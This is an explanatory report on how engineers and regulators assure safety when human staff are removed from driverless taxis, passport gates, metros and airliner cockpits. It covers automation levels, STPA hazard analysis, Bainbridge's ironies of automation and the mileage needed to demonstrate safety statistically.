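# Driverless taxis, automated airports and reduced-crew cockpits: assuring safety when human staff are removed

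## What is being automated and what safety assurance means

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that an outsider can examine, that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers' safety arguments for railways, power stations and aircraft have usually relied on a trained person to notice and correct equipment faults. Companies and governments are now removing that person in some places and asking to do so in others. Taxis in several cities carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, machines at airports compare travellers' faces with their passports, and aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot should fly alone for long stretches of a flight. In each case, an engineer at the company or an official at a regulator has to judge whether the system is safe without the person who used to run it.

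### A taxi, a cockpit and a passport gate

A traveller might ride to an airport in a driverless taxi, fly abroad and enter the other country through a passport gate. In the taxi, software steers and brakes, monitors the road, plans each manoeuvre and signals to other road users, as a driver would in traffic. Nobody sits in the front. In taxis run by Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the American market, a passenger who wants to get out early can use a Pull Over command to send the car to a safe stopping place, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. These taxis have no driver on board at all, but they operate only on certain streets of certain cities.

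On the aircraft, an autopilot holds the heading, height and speed for most of the flight. This technology is decades older than the taxi's. Still, two pilots always fly the aircraft together in normal commercial air transport, according to a study for EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. Manufacturers have suggested to EASA that existing cockpit automation would let one pilot handle much of the cruise while the other sleeps, an example of reduced-crew operations. Regulators do not permit this on large airliners, and EASA's research found too little evidence that it would be as safe as today's practice, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025).

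At passport gates, a camera and a document reader compare the traveller's face with the passport, a check that border officers used to make by eye. The gates only partly replace officers, who still deal with the people the gates turn away, and some travellers never use them. Goldstuck reports in *Travel tech* that an industry coalition, launched in October 2026 to promote face recognition in travel, has committed to keeping alternatives for passengers who prefer conventional checks. He doubts that passengers about to miss a flight will always feel free to choose them.

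### The position in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, Waymo was running 4,000 vehicles in 15 US cities (The Straits Times, *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*). Its paid rides had grown from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 (Infobae, *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos*, 2026), and California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). Tesla opened its service in San Antonio on 9 November and had more than 1,500 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas that month, up from 42 in May, though registration does not show how many were carrying passengers (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026*, 2026). On 2 December, Uber and the Hyundai-backed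 company Motional announced that they had removed safety drivers, who monitor the automation from inside a test vehicle and intervene, from their Las Vegas taxis. Commercial driverless taxis also run in China and the United Arab Emirates, while Waymo is still testing in London (Mynet, *Robot Taksiler Nerelerde Yaygın?*, 2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, although its taxis still serve surface streets (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Airports, which counted 9.8 billion passengers in 2025, were adding face recognition while keeping staffed desks. The two-pilot rule for airline cockpits remained in force, and in September EASA was still working towards specific requirements for artificial intelligence in aviation (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026).

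### Who notices a failure and who handles it

The car industry has more exact terms than "driverless". SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere). *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which SAE published with the international standards body ISO, bases the levels on who drives and who handles the fallback, meaning the response when something breaks or when the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for.

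At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed at the same time while the human supervises. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, summarizes this as "You drive, you monitor" in its *Levels of Automation* chart. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* points out that the automation need not warn of a problem. The human has to spot it and step in, and often takes the blame for any crash.

Level 3 is the lowest level at which a car is said to have an automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated conditions without supervision from the person in the seat. That person may stop watching the road but must remain ready to take over. If a radar sensor fails, for example, the ADS detects the fault, asks the person to intervene, slows down and keeps driving for several seconds while they take the wheel. The ADS notices most faults, but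 the person still has to deal with them. The person also has to notice some faults without being alerted. In the ISO and SAE taxonomy's example of a burst tyre, the person is supposed to feel that the car is handling badly and respond.

At Level 4 the ADS must handle its own failures, so no one in the vehicle need be ready to take over. When the trip cannot continue, the ADS must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, meaning stopped and stable. A taxi that loses its main electrical supply might switch to a backup, turn on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder and call for help. Some Level 3 cars can also park themselves on a clear shoulder, but they remain at Level 3 because they cannot do so every time they need to. Under the taxonomy, even a stop in the current lane can count as a minimal risk condition. If a failure disables the ADS itself, a separate function of the vehicle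 must bring it to a controlled stop on its existing path.

A Level 4 system differs from a Level 5 one because it is limited to an operational design domain, the stated places, speeds, weather and traffic in which it is meant to work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of one feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a single neighbourhood in good weather. A vehicle can therefore be driverless on one road and need a driver on the next. After California's freeway order, Waymo said it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

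The levels describe the roles a designer expects the human and the machine to play, not how good the system is. These roles stay the same whatever happens in practice, so a driver who ignores the road at Level 1 is still the driver. A Level 4 label likewise records what the designer intends, and evidence that the system fulfils that intention must come from elsewhere.

### Four roles in one seat

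An ordinary taxi driver has four roles and seldom needs to distinguish between them. The driver drives the taxi, watches for signs that the vehicle is going wrong, takes over when an automatic function fails, and helps people, such as a passenger who feels ill or a police officer who wants the road clear. Automation separates these roles, as the following comparison shows.

| Setting | Doing the task | Watching the machine | Taking over | Helping people |
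|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 car | System steers and controls speed; driver does the rest | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| Level 3 car | ADS | ADS for most faults; the person for some obvious ones | The person in the seat | The person in the seat |
| Level 4 taxi | ADS | ADS, which must detect its own failures | ADS, by reaching a minimal risk condition | Company staff, often remote |
| Passport gate | Gate compares face and document | Border staff | Border staff | Border staff |
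| Airliner on autopilot | Autopilot holds the flight path | Two pilots | Two pilots | Pilots and cabin crew |

"Doing" is the only column in which the task has passed from human to machine in every row. A Level 2 car can steer smoothly for an hour and still depend on its driver to notice an imminent collision. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on taking over. Under the taxonomy, a Level 3 ADS can do all of the driving but may not be able to perform the fallback every time one is needed. A manufacturer with an excellent driving system must therefore also build and test a reliable fallback before the driver's seat can be empty.

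Even at Level 4, human staff are still responsible for helping people. The taxonomy classes this work as part of fleet operations, which include managing emergencies, answering customers and dealing with the police on the vehicle's behalf. Infobae reports that Waymo now lets teenagers ride alone in eight areas, and that if one has trouble, support staff contact the teenager and can bring a parent into a three-way call and order another car. Motional's passengers in Las Vegas can use the app or the car's screen to reach employees based in the city. Remote staff can also direct a stuck taxi. Engineers call this remote assistance if the vehicle still controls its own motion, and remote driving if the person steers and brakes directly.

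Watching is the role most easily lost, because a fallback begins only after something has detected the need for one. In May 2026 a Waymo taxi took Elliot Slade and his fiancée through a freeway construction zone with police in pursuit. Slade told CBS News that there were signs and lights, and that the car sped up. A human driver could have made the same wrong turn, but would probably have understood what a police car behind meant. The passengers understood, but they were not in charge of the vehicle. Some taxis give passengers no means of driving. Tesla's Cybercab, for example, has no steering wheel or pedals, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe*.

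### Safety, security and availability

An automated system can be judged on safety, security or availability, and at an airport these judgements often differ. Safety means that no one is hurt, security means that no dangerous person or object gets through, and availability means that the service keeps working. When a passport gate accepts the wrong person as the holder of a document, engineers call the error a false match, and it is a security failure. When the gate rejects the rightful holder, the error is a false non-match, and it reduces availability because the traveller has to join a queue. A gate that stays shut all day lets no impostor through but provides no service. If staff respond by waving everyone past, they restore the service but remove the security check.

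The distinction matters when a supplier or an airport offers figures as proof of progress. Goldstuck cites data from SITA, an aviation technology company, showing that the rate of mishandled baggage fell by 23% in 2025, and an automated system at Thai Airways that cut the time to reroute a bag from three minutes to one second. Both figures show real gains in availability, but neither measures whether screening would have found a weapon in the bag.

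With driverless taxis, the tension is mostly between safety and availability. Engadget reports that a malfunction in Wuhan stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road. A stationary taxi is unlikely to hit anyone, but a hundred of them can delay an ambulance, so a loss of service can endanger people who aren't passengers. An airliner's safety depends even more on availability. It cannot stop in the air and wait for a technician, so whatever keeps it under control has to remain available until it lands. This partly explains why cockpit automation, the oldest on the traveller's journey, has not replaced either pilot.

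### What the evidence has to be about

Because no transport system is perfectly safe, automated systems are usually compared with a human benchmark, the crash or error rate of people doing the same work in comparable conditions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's taxis had roughly 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025, while Waymo itself reports a 94% reduction in accidents with serious injuries, according to Engadget. These figures are compatible because they measure different events, but both depend on which human drivers and roads the analysts chose. Tesla's statement that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries, which Texas Public Radio quotes from the company's website, is weaker evidence because it includes no benchmark and a small fleet can go a long time without injuring anyone by luck. Aviation regulators use a related test, the equivalent level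 of safety, which requires a new arrangement to be at least as safe as the one it replaces.

An average rate can also hide common-cause failures, in which one fault or event disables many vehicles or gates at once, or several backups that were supposed to be independent. Human staff rarely fail this way, but a hundred vehicles running the same software can stop together, as they did in Wuhan. They can also share an undiscovered flaw. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 taxis in June 2026 after several failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, and in a later incident three of its vehicles drove into the same closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame.

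Engineers bring all this together in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The setting matters because good results on city streets do not show how a vehicle will behave among freeway roadworks, and California's order treats the two separately. CBS News reports that, to have the freeway ban lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and that the department will review the corrections before it decides.

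## Listing the removed person's safety work and limiting where the system runs

Engineers writing a safety case for a driverless taxi start by listing everything the driver did to keep people safe, because they have to account for all of it. Job descriptions leave out much of this work. A driving examiner checks that a candidate can steer, park and obey signals, but not that they would smell burning plastic or notice that a passenger had stopped answering. To find such tasks, analysts need to ride with working drivers, interview them and read accounts of past incidents, asking each time what would have happened without a driver.

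### What a taxi driver and a border officer do

Part of a taxi driver's inventory might look like this.

| Driver's task | What the driver relies on | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Following a police officer who waves cars through a red light | Sight, and knowing that the officer overrides the signal | Software that reads gestures, or remote staff who can see the scene |
| Noticing smoke, a burning smell or an odd vibration | Smell, sight, hearing, touch | Smoke detection inside and outside the car, sensors on its parts |
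| Noticing that a passenger is ill | The mirror, conversation, a sudden silence | Cabin cameras, a call button, staff who answer |
| Telling a passenger to wait before opening the door | Mirrors and voice | Spoken warnings, door locks |
| Checking that the doors are shut and the luggage is out | A look round, or getting out | Powered doors, sensors, a helper at the kerb |
| Calling for help and moving the car after a crash | Judgement about injuries and traffic | Crash detection, remote staff |

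Replacements for the removed person often cover only part of a task. A passenger who has fainted cannot press a call button, and a smoke detector in the cabin will not detect a house fire down the street. According to Engadget, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled over a hundred vehicles that failed to identify smoke in July 2026, after one drove into an active emergency.

Other tasks are so ordinary that designers can overlook them. Waymo's taxis cannot close their own doors, and the company has hired DoorDash couriers to shut doors that passengers leave open, according to Fortune (2026). Zoox's vehicle and the taxi that Waymo developed with the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr have powered doors, InsideEVs notes. At San José airport, a Waymo drove away with Di Jin's luggage after he pressed the button to open the boot, according to Your Mileage May Vary's *Man Took Waymo to Airport; Car Drove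 Off With His Luggage*. Jin lost only time and money, but the same error could injure a passenger who was still climbing out.

After a crash, a remote worker may take over the driver's duties. In January 2026, a Waymo taxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. A driver would have done both, but the agent could not get out and see how badly the child was hurt.

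A border officer has a shorter list of tasks: comparing the traveller's face with the passport, checking the document for tampering, and asking about the trip to catch answers that do not fit. The officer may also notice a child who seems afraid of the adult beside them, a traveller who is about to collapse, or somebody slipping through behind another person. A passport gate takes over the comparison and some of the document check. The remaining tasks fall to the staff in the hall, who can do them only if the airport places them within sight of the gates and gives them time to look.

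### Working through one hazard with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one method for tracing how a missing task could end in an injury, which an inventory does not show. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, contrast it with older methods that divide a machine into parts and estimate how often each part will fail. They object that accidents also happen when every part works. They give the example of a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device to disable any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the devices detected the ferries' motion and, as designed, disabled the cars, which then blocked the ferries until tow trucks removed them.

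STPA begins with losses, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. If engineers want to prevent a taxi from pulling away while a passenger is half out of the door, the loss is death or injury to the passenger or anyone nearby.

The next step is to name the hazard, a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its environment. Here the hazard is that the taxi moves while a person is partly outside it. A broken door sensor would be a cause of this hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn against confusing causes with hazards, because an analyst who starts from the broken sensor may never consider what happens when the sensor works. The analysts must also decide what belongs to the system. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026), which applies an adapted form of STPA to a Level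 4 vehicle, counts the occupants as part of the system and other road users as part of its environment. If occupants are part of the system, designers have to plan for passengers who open doors when it is unsafe.

Engineers turn the hazard into a safety constraint that the taxi must not move while anyone is partly outside it. They add a second constraint that, if this happens anyway, the taxi must detect it and limit the harm.

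Constraints that look complete can still leave gaps. In a worked example about car doors, *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (2023) lists two hazards: a passenger opens a door while the car is moving, or cannot open it while the car is stationary and, for example, on fire. Preventing both leads to the rule that the doors are locked if and only if the car is moving. Under that rule, the doors would unlock at every red light where the car stopped. According to a crash report Waymo filed with NHTSA (2026), a passenger in San Francisco opened a door in March 2026 while the car was in a queue at a red light and a cyclist was approaching in the bicycle lane, and a collision followed. A better rule would distinguish stops for passengers from stops in traffic and still let people escape a fire.

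Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives each command and what information comes back. In an ordinary taxi, the driver works the brakes and gets information from the mirrors, the sound of the door and the passenger's voice. In a driverless taxi, the ADS controls the motor and brakes and gets signals from door switches and perhaps seat sensors or cabin cameras. The passenger controls the door handle. The diagram shows that a passenger's shout will not reach the ADS unless somebody designs a path for it.

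The analysts then ask how each command could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas list four ways and claim there are no others. For the command to move, the four ways are as follows.

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Given in the wrong situation | The taxi sets off while the passenger has one foot on the road |
| Not given when needed | The taxi stays still with a wheel on the passenger's foot |
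| Given too early, too late or out of order | The taxi sets off as the door closes, before the passenger has pulled a bag strap clear |
| Applied too long or stopped too soon | The taxi rolls on after the passenger has opened the door |

The last step is to identify possible causes. The ADS may have a fault or follow a badly written rule. Its stored picture of the situation, which Leveson and Thomas call the process model, may also be wrong. For example, if a door closes on a bag strap, the switch correctly registers a closed door, but the ADS wrongly treats the passenger as clear. The ADS may also give the right command and still not get the right result, as when a car brakes on ice and slides. Each cause leads to a design requirement or a test, such as closing the door on straps, coats and a dummy hand.

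A crash in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025 shows why the less obvious entries on the list matter. Waymo's report to NHTSA (2025) describes two passengers who took off their seat belts and opened a rear door while the car was moving. The car detected the open door and began to slow in its lane. One passenger stepped out, the rear tyre came to rest on his foot, and the car stayed there until rescuers lifted it. Waymo's account describes no malfunction. The car rolled on for too long and then did not move when it needed to, whereas a driver would probably have heard the passenger and known that he was trapped. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* (2026) reports that a passer-by heard him screaming and called for help.

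Accounts differ on how the incident began. KQED reports that a police officer overheard the passenger, a teenager, saying the car had told him to get out, while Waymo said he had opened the door at 35 mph. An STPA team would examine both possibilities without needing to settle the dispute. Waymo reported to NHTSA that in June 2026 another of its cars in San Francisco, running a later version of the software, detected an open door and slowed in its lane, but its rear tyre still touched the passenger who was getting out. Braking harder might have prevented that, but could also throw a passenger out of the open door or cause a collision from behind.

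Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, along with many more, and at lower cost. They are promoting the method, so this claim needs independent support. They also acknowledge that STPA looks for the worst case and ignores how likely each scenario is. Engineers can use it to identify what to prevent, but they need other evidence to show that a driverless taxi injures fewer people than a human driver would.

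### Bainbridge's ironies and the empty seat

Automating the easy tasks on the list and leaving the rest to a person works badly. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about chemical plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable still leave them whatever the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of jobs, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

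Taking over is harder than doing the job all along. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, and people gain it mainly by acting and seeing the results. The operator also lacks a current sense of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must respond to an alarm at once has no such time, even though the alarm probably means that conditions are unusual and require more skill than normal.

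Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Better automation makes the problem worse, because failures become rarer and operators get less practice. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training. If this argument is right, safety drivers in test vehicles will also lose concentration.

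Supporters of driverless vehicles can reply that if the vehicle handles its own failures, nobody has to regain skill and awareness within seconds to take over. Bainbridge's paper partly supports this argument. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, but noted that an aircraft in flight cannot do this. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system. A taxi can usually stop, so the argument is much stronger for taxis than for airliners, where the second pilot's tasks continue until landing.

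The reply does not deal with improvisation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although few of their solutions, including procedures and automation, would work without it. Bainbridge similarly argued that written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so they depend on operators to fill the gaps. For example, a driver who finds a tyre on somebody's foot can respond without a procedure. Removing the driver also makes design errors more dangerous, because nobody in the car can compensate for them. Some of the work the automation doesn't do passes to couriers, passers-by and police officers, and some to remote staff, who may have attention problems too.

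I would not count this as a decisive objection to driverless taxis, since human drivers improvise badly as well as brilliantly.

 It does give engineers a reason to choose a setting in which drivers seldom need to improvise.

### Restricting the setting

If engineers cannot automate a task, they can sometimes run the system where the task rarely arises. A company that keeps its taxis off freeways does not have to show they can merge at 65 mph. This is how an operational design domain works as a safety measure, and unattended metros have relied on the same idea for decades.

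Railway engineers classify train operation by Grade of Automation. At the first two grades, a driver stays on board to drive or supervise. UITP, the International Association of Public Transport, says that trains at Grade of Automation 4 (GoA4) run with no operating staff on board and that such services have existed for over 40 years. Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* reports that there were 1,686 km of GoA4 lines in 2023, about 9% of the world's metro length. The operator RATP Dev puts the current total at over 2,300 km, according to Railway PRO's *Study*.

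A metro removes much of the driver's work by changing the surroundings. Rails steer the train, and signalling keeps trains apart. Doors along the platform edge stop people from falling or climbing onto the track, so the train rarely has to recognise a person ahead. An older UITP survey, reported in International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*, found such doors at 85% of stations on automated lines. It also found that 14% of the stations opened since 2006 used intrusion detection, which raises an alarm when something enters the track. Control-room staff monitor the line and handle the remaining work.

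Sydney's newest driverless section, a converted 130-year-old railway, needed extensive building work and testing before it opened on 30 October 2026. Builders fitted 360 platform doors at ten stations and more than 1,300 gap fillers, because some platforms curve away from the train, according to OKDIARIO's *Una vía de tren de 130 años convertida en metro sin conductor* (2026). Staff ran more than 130 test scenarios over five weeks. In one, which took over a year to prepare, firefighters and police evacuated about 300 volunteers from a train with a simulated fire. The independent national rail safety regulator gave its final approval nine days before the section opened.

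In Wuhan, the last part of the driverless Line 12 opened a day before Sydney's extension. The line runs entirely underground, its trains monitor the track with sensors and image analysis, and the control centre can take over a train remotely, according to Antena 3's *Chinezii au inaugurat o linie circulară de metrou SF* (2026). Trains on a line labelled GoA4 can still carry staff. A photograph in Global Times' *Tianjin Metro Line 8 and its extension line officially start initial operation* (2026) shows a staff member monitoring a train from the driver's cab when Tianjin's Line 8 opened on 28 November 2026.

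Baggage tractor routes at airports are more controlled than a street but less controlled than a metro line. The airport decides who may drive near the aircraft, trains them, sets low speed limits and can close a route. But ground crew walk among the vehicles and aircraft cross their path, so a driverless tractor needs to detect obstacles much as a driverless taxi does. A list of the human driver's safety work would also include spotting a fallen suitcase, a fuel spill, or loose debris that a jet engine could suck in. A tractor carries no passengers who might fall ill or open a door, and at low speed it can stop in a short distance. Those advantages support a safety case for that airport's routes, but provide little evidence that the tractor would be safe on a public road.

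### What carries over to open streets

Taxi companies can copy several of the metro's methods, including removing staff in stages. On Delhi's Magenta Line, operators stayed in the cab from May 2024 while engineers phased out the driving console. From August, they could move around the train. They then rode only every other train, and left altogether in May 2025. The metro safety commissioner approved each stage, according to India TV's *After Magenta Line, Delhi Metro's Pink Line to go driverless*. Taxi companies can also rehearse with firefighters and police, seek independent approval, and link the doors to the command to move.

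Driverless taxis cannot rely on barriers as metros do, because a city cannot put platform doors along every kerb and taxis stop at thousands of places that nobody designed for boarding. Jalopnik's *Cyclist Sues Waymo After Getting Doored By Its Driverless Taxi* describes a San Francisco case in which a taxi pulled into a bike lane and a passenger opened a door into the cyclist Jenifer Hanki. Hanki says in a lawsuit that Waymo's Safe Exit system failed to warn the occupants. Taxis also have no equivalent of metro signalling, because no control room directs the other cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Nor can a taxi company rely on stopping as a metro does, since a halted train waits on a track closed to other traffic.

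Even on a metro, barriers do not control passengers inside the train. In 2025 UITP published guidance for unattended (GoA4) lines on spontaneous evacuation, in which passengers leave a train without waiting for instructions. Taxi passengers can do the same anywhere on the route. Waymo recorded both the Scottsdale crash and the June 2026 San Francisco crash as occurring within the operational design domain, so restricting the streets would not have prevented either.

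Limits on where a car drives are also easier to enforce than limits on the conditions it drives in. Software can compare a car's position with a map, but a rule against driving through floods works only if the car, or somebody at the company, detects the water. Waymo issued a recall in 2026 after several taxis drove into flooded streets, Engadget reports. During a mass power cut on 22 December 2025, many of its cars blocked streets in San Francisco and the company suspended service, according to KQED. In both cases, Waymo had chosen to serve the streets, but the conditions on them had changed. A useful description of the domain therefore covers such conditions, how the car or the company will detect each one, and what the car must do when it occurs mid-journey.

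## Setting the safety target and counting the evidence it needs

Once a company has listed the driver's tasks and chosen the streets its taxis will use, somebody has to decide how often the taxis can be allowed to hurt people. This safety target determines how much evidence the company needs, and some targets that sound sensible require more driving than a new fleet could do before launch.

### Candidate targets

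The simplest target is to do better than the average human driver. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Waymo employees Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, puts the American rate for 2024 at 1.20 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, based on 39,345 deaths over 3.3 trillion miles. A fleet with a lower rate on comparable roads saves lives as it replaces human drivers.

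The average covers very different drivers and vehicles, though. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock note that 41% of fatal crashes involved alcohol and 10% distraction. The average also includes motorcyclists, who died at a rate of about 23 per 100 million miles. The benchmark also changes over time. It fell from 3.35 deaths per 100 million miles in 1976 to 1.09 in 2013, and had risen again by 2024.

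A stricter target is to beat a sober and attentive driver. Drunk driving is already illegal, and people who order a taxi expect a sober driver, so a company can hardly defend its software by comparing it with drunk drivers. But this benchmark is hard to measure. If drunk drivers cover only a small share of all miles, excluding alcohol-related crashes would cut the 2013 rate from 1.09 to about 0.64. However, alcohol does not cause all of these crashes, and mileage figures do not show who was sober. A fleet whose rate fell between the two benchmarks would also miss the stricter target, even though it would save lives.

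Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that a good average can hide new risks. Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over a certain distance, and that a driverless fleet would kill 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians over the same distance. Total deaths would fall by 30%, but pedestrians, who never agreed to ride in the taxis, would be in more danger. Regulators could therefore require that no group of road users ends up worse off.

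That rule protects people who gain nothing from the service, but in this example it would also block a fleet that saved 30 lives. It is also hard to check, because deaths within any one group are rarer than deaths overall. If a regulator compared 20 groups at 95% confidence, about one would look worse by chance even if the fleet were exactly as safe as human drivers for every group.

Regulators could instead set a target failure rate that does not depend on human drivers, so it would not shift when people drove better or worse. Engineers could design to it from the start, but someone would still have to justify the number.

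The best-known fixed rate comes from aviation, where engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would average one such failure per century. If American drivers averaged 25 mph in 2013, they caused one death about every 3.7 million hours, some 270 times as often. The comparison is loose, because one airliner crash can kill hundreds of people and the aviation figure applies to each way the equipment could fail rather than to accidents as a whole. Since a taxi can usually stop safely, holding it to the aviation figure might keep a life-saving system off the road.

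### What waiting costs

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to estimate that loss in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). As RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) explains, they modelled American road deaths under 500 possible futures. In one, automated cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer than the average driver, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in every future, and in most it also saved more in the near term.

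Much of the benefit depends on the assumption that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. Kalra also conceded that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than waiting would. She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that her husband was president of Nuro, an automated-vehicle company, and says he had no influence on the work.

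The study is a good argument against demanding perfection, but a weaker reply to Koopman, because a total of lives saved does not show who is newly at risk. It also assumes that the cars are 10% safer when they go on sale, which a regulator would have to check.

### How many miles without a death

A company might try to prove that its vehicles are safe by driving them a long way without killing anybody. A short calculation gives the distance it needs.

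Let *r* be the chance of a death on any one mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *n* times, which for a very small *r* is almost exactly e^(−*rn*). Now suppose that the fleet is no safer than the benchmark. It could still have a clean record through luck, and e^(−*rn*) is the chance of that. To claim 95% confidence, the company must drive until this chance has fallen to 5%, or in general to one minus the confidence. Taking logarithms gives the formula:

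miles needed = −ln(1 − confidence) / rate

At 95% confidence the formula's numerator is almost exactly 3, so the fleet must cover about three times the average distance between deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this is 275 million miles at a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same formula gives the amount of evidence needed for the other targets.

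| Target | Rate to beat | Distance or time without a failure, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average American driver, 2024 | 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles | 250 million miles |
| Average American driver, 2013 | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Sober driver (rough estimate) | 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles | About 470 million miles |
| A group that accounts for a fifth of 2013 deaths | 0.22 deaths per 100 million miles | About 1.4 billion miles |
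| Aviation's figure | 1 catastrophic failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours |

In 2016 no company had a hundred test cars. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, according to company disclosures cited in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026). The largest fleet can therefore collect this much evidence, but only after years of carrying passengers, so a company about to remove its first safety drivers cannot have it yet.

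The 95% confidence level means that a fleet as deadly as the benchmark would have only a one-in-twenty chance of driving that many miles without a death. It is not the probability that the fleet is safe. The choice of 95% is a convention. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for individual components, which would reduce the requirement to about 64 million miles, while 99% would raise it to about 420 million.

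Even a fleet twice as safe as the benchmark would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. If the company plans from the start to allow one death, it needs to drive about 435 million miles.

The formula also assumes that the test miles have the same mix of risks as the miles the company wants to make claims about. Scanlon and colleagues describe how this assumption can fail in San Francisco, where one company did its early driverless testing in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, its cars moved to busier areas, and the human crash rate where they drove was over 30% higher than the county's. Comparing the early test miles with the whole county would have made the taxis look safer than they were.

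### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

The zero-death test shows only that a fleet is unlikely to be worse than the benchmark. To show that the fleet is better by a given amount, analysts must count deaths and compare them with the number human drivers would have caused, and random variation then becomes the main problem.

Suppose a fleet is 20% safer than the 2013 average. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. The gap is 11 deaths, but chance alone will typically move the fleet's count by six or seven either way. Kalra and Paddock found that over this distance the fleet would have only an even chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. To raise its chance to 80%, it would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take their hundred cars about 500 years.

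Halving the improvement roughly quadruples the miles needed to detect it. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. In *The Enemy of Good*, cars go on sale at a 10% improvement, which would take about 51 billion miles to detect by the same formula. A regulator who adopted that threshold could not confirm from deaths that a new car had reached it.

According to the study, these calculations are optimistic because they treat the human rate as known exactly. A regulator could require less evidence by using a non-inferiority test, which cars pass if they are shown to be not much worse than human drivers. If the fleet is actually 20% safer and the regulator only wants to rule out its being more than 10% worse, the requirement falls from 11 billion miles to about 5 billion, but the public would have to accept the possibility that the fleet is up to 10% worse than human drivers.

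### A billion flight hours

For the aviation target, the zero-event formula requires 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure. One aircraft flying nonstop would take about 340,000 years to log them, and a hundred aircraft would take about 3,400.

Butler and Finelli, then working at NASA, made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a requirement ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and calculated how long engineers would wait, on average, to see one failure. The wait would be 1.14 million years with one copy of the system on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

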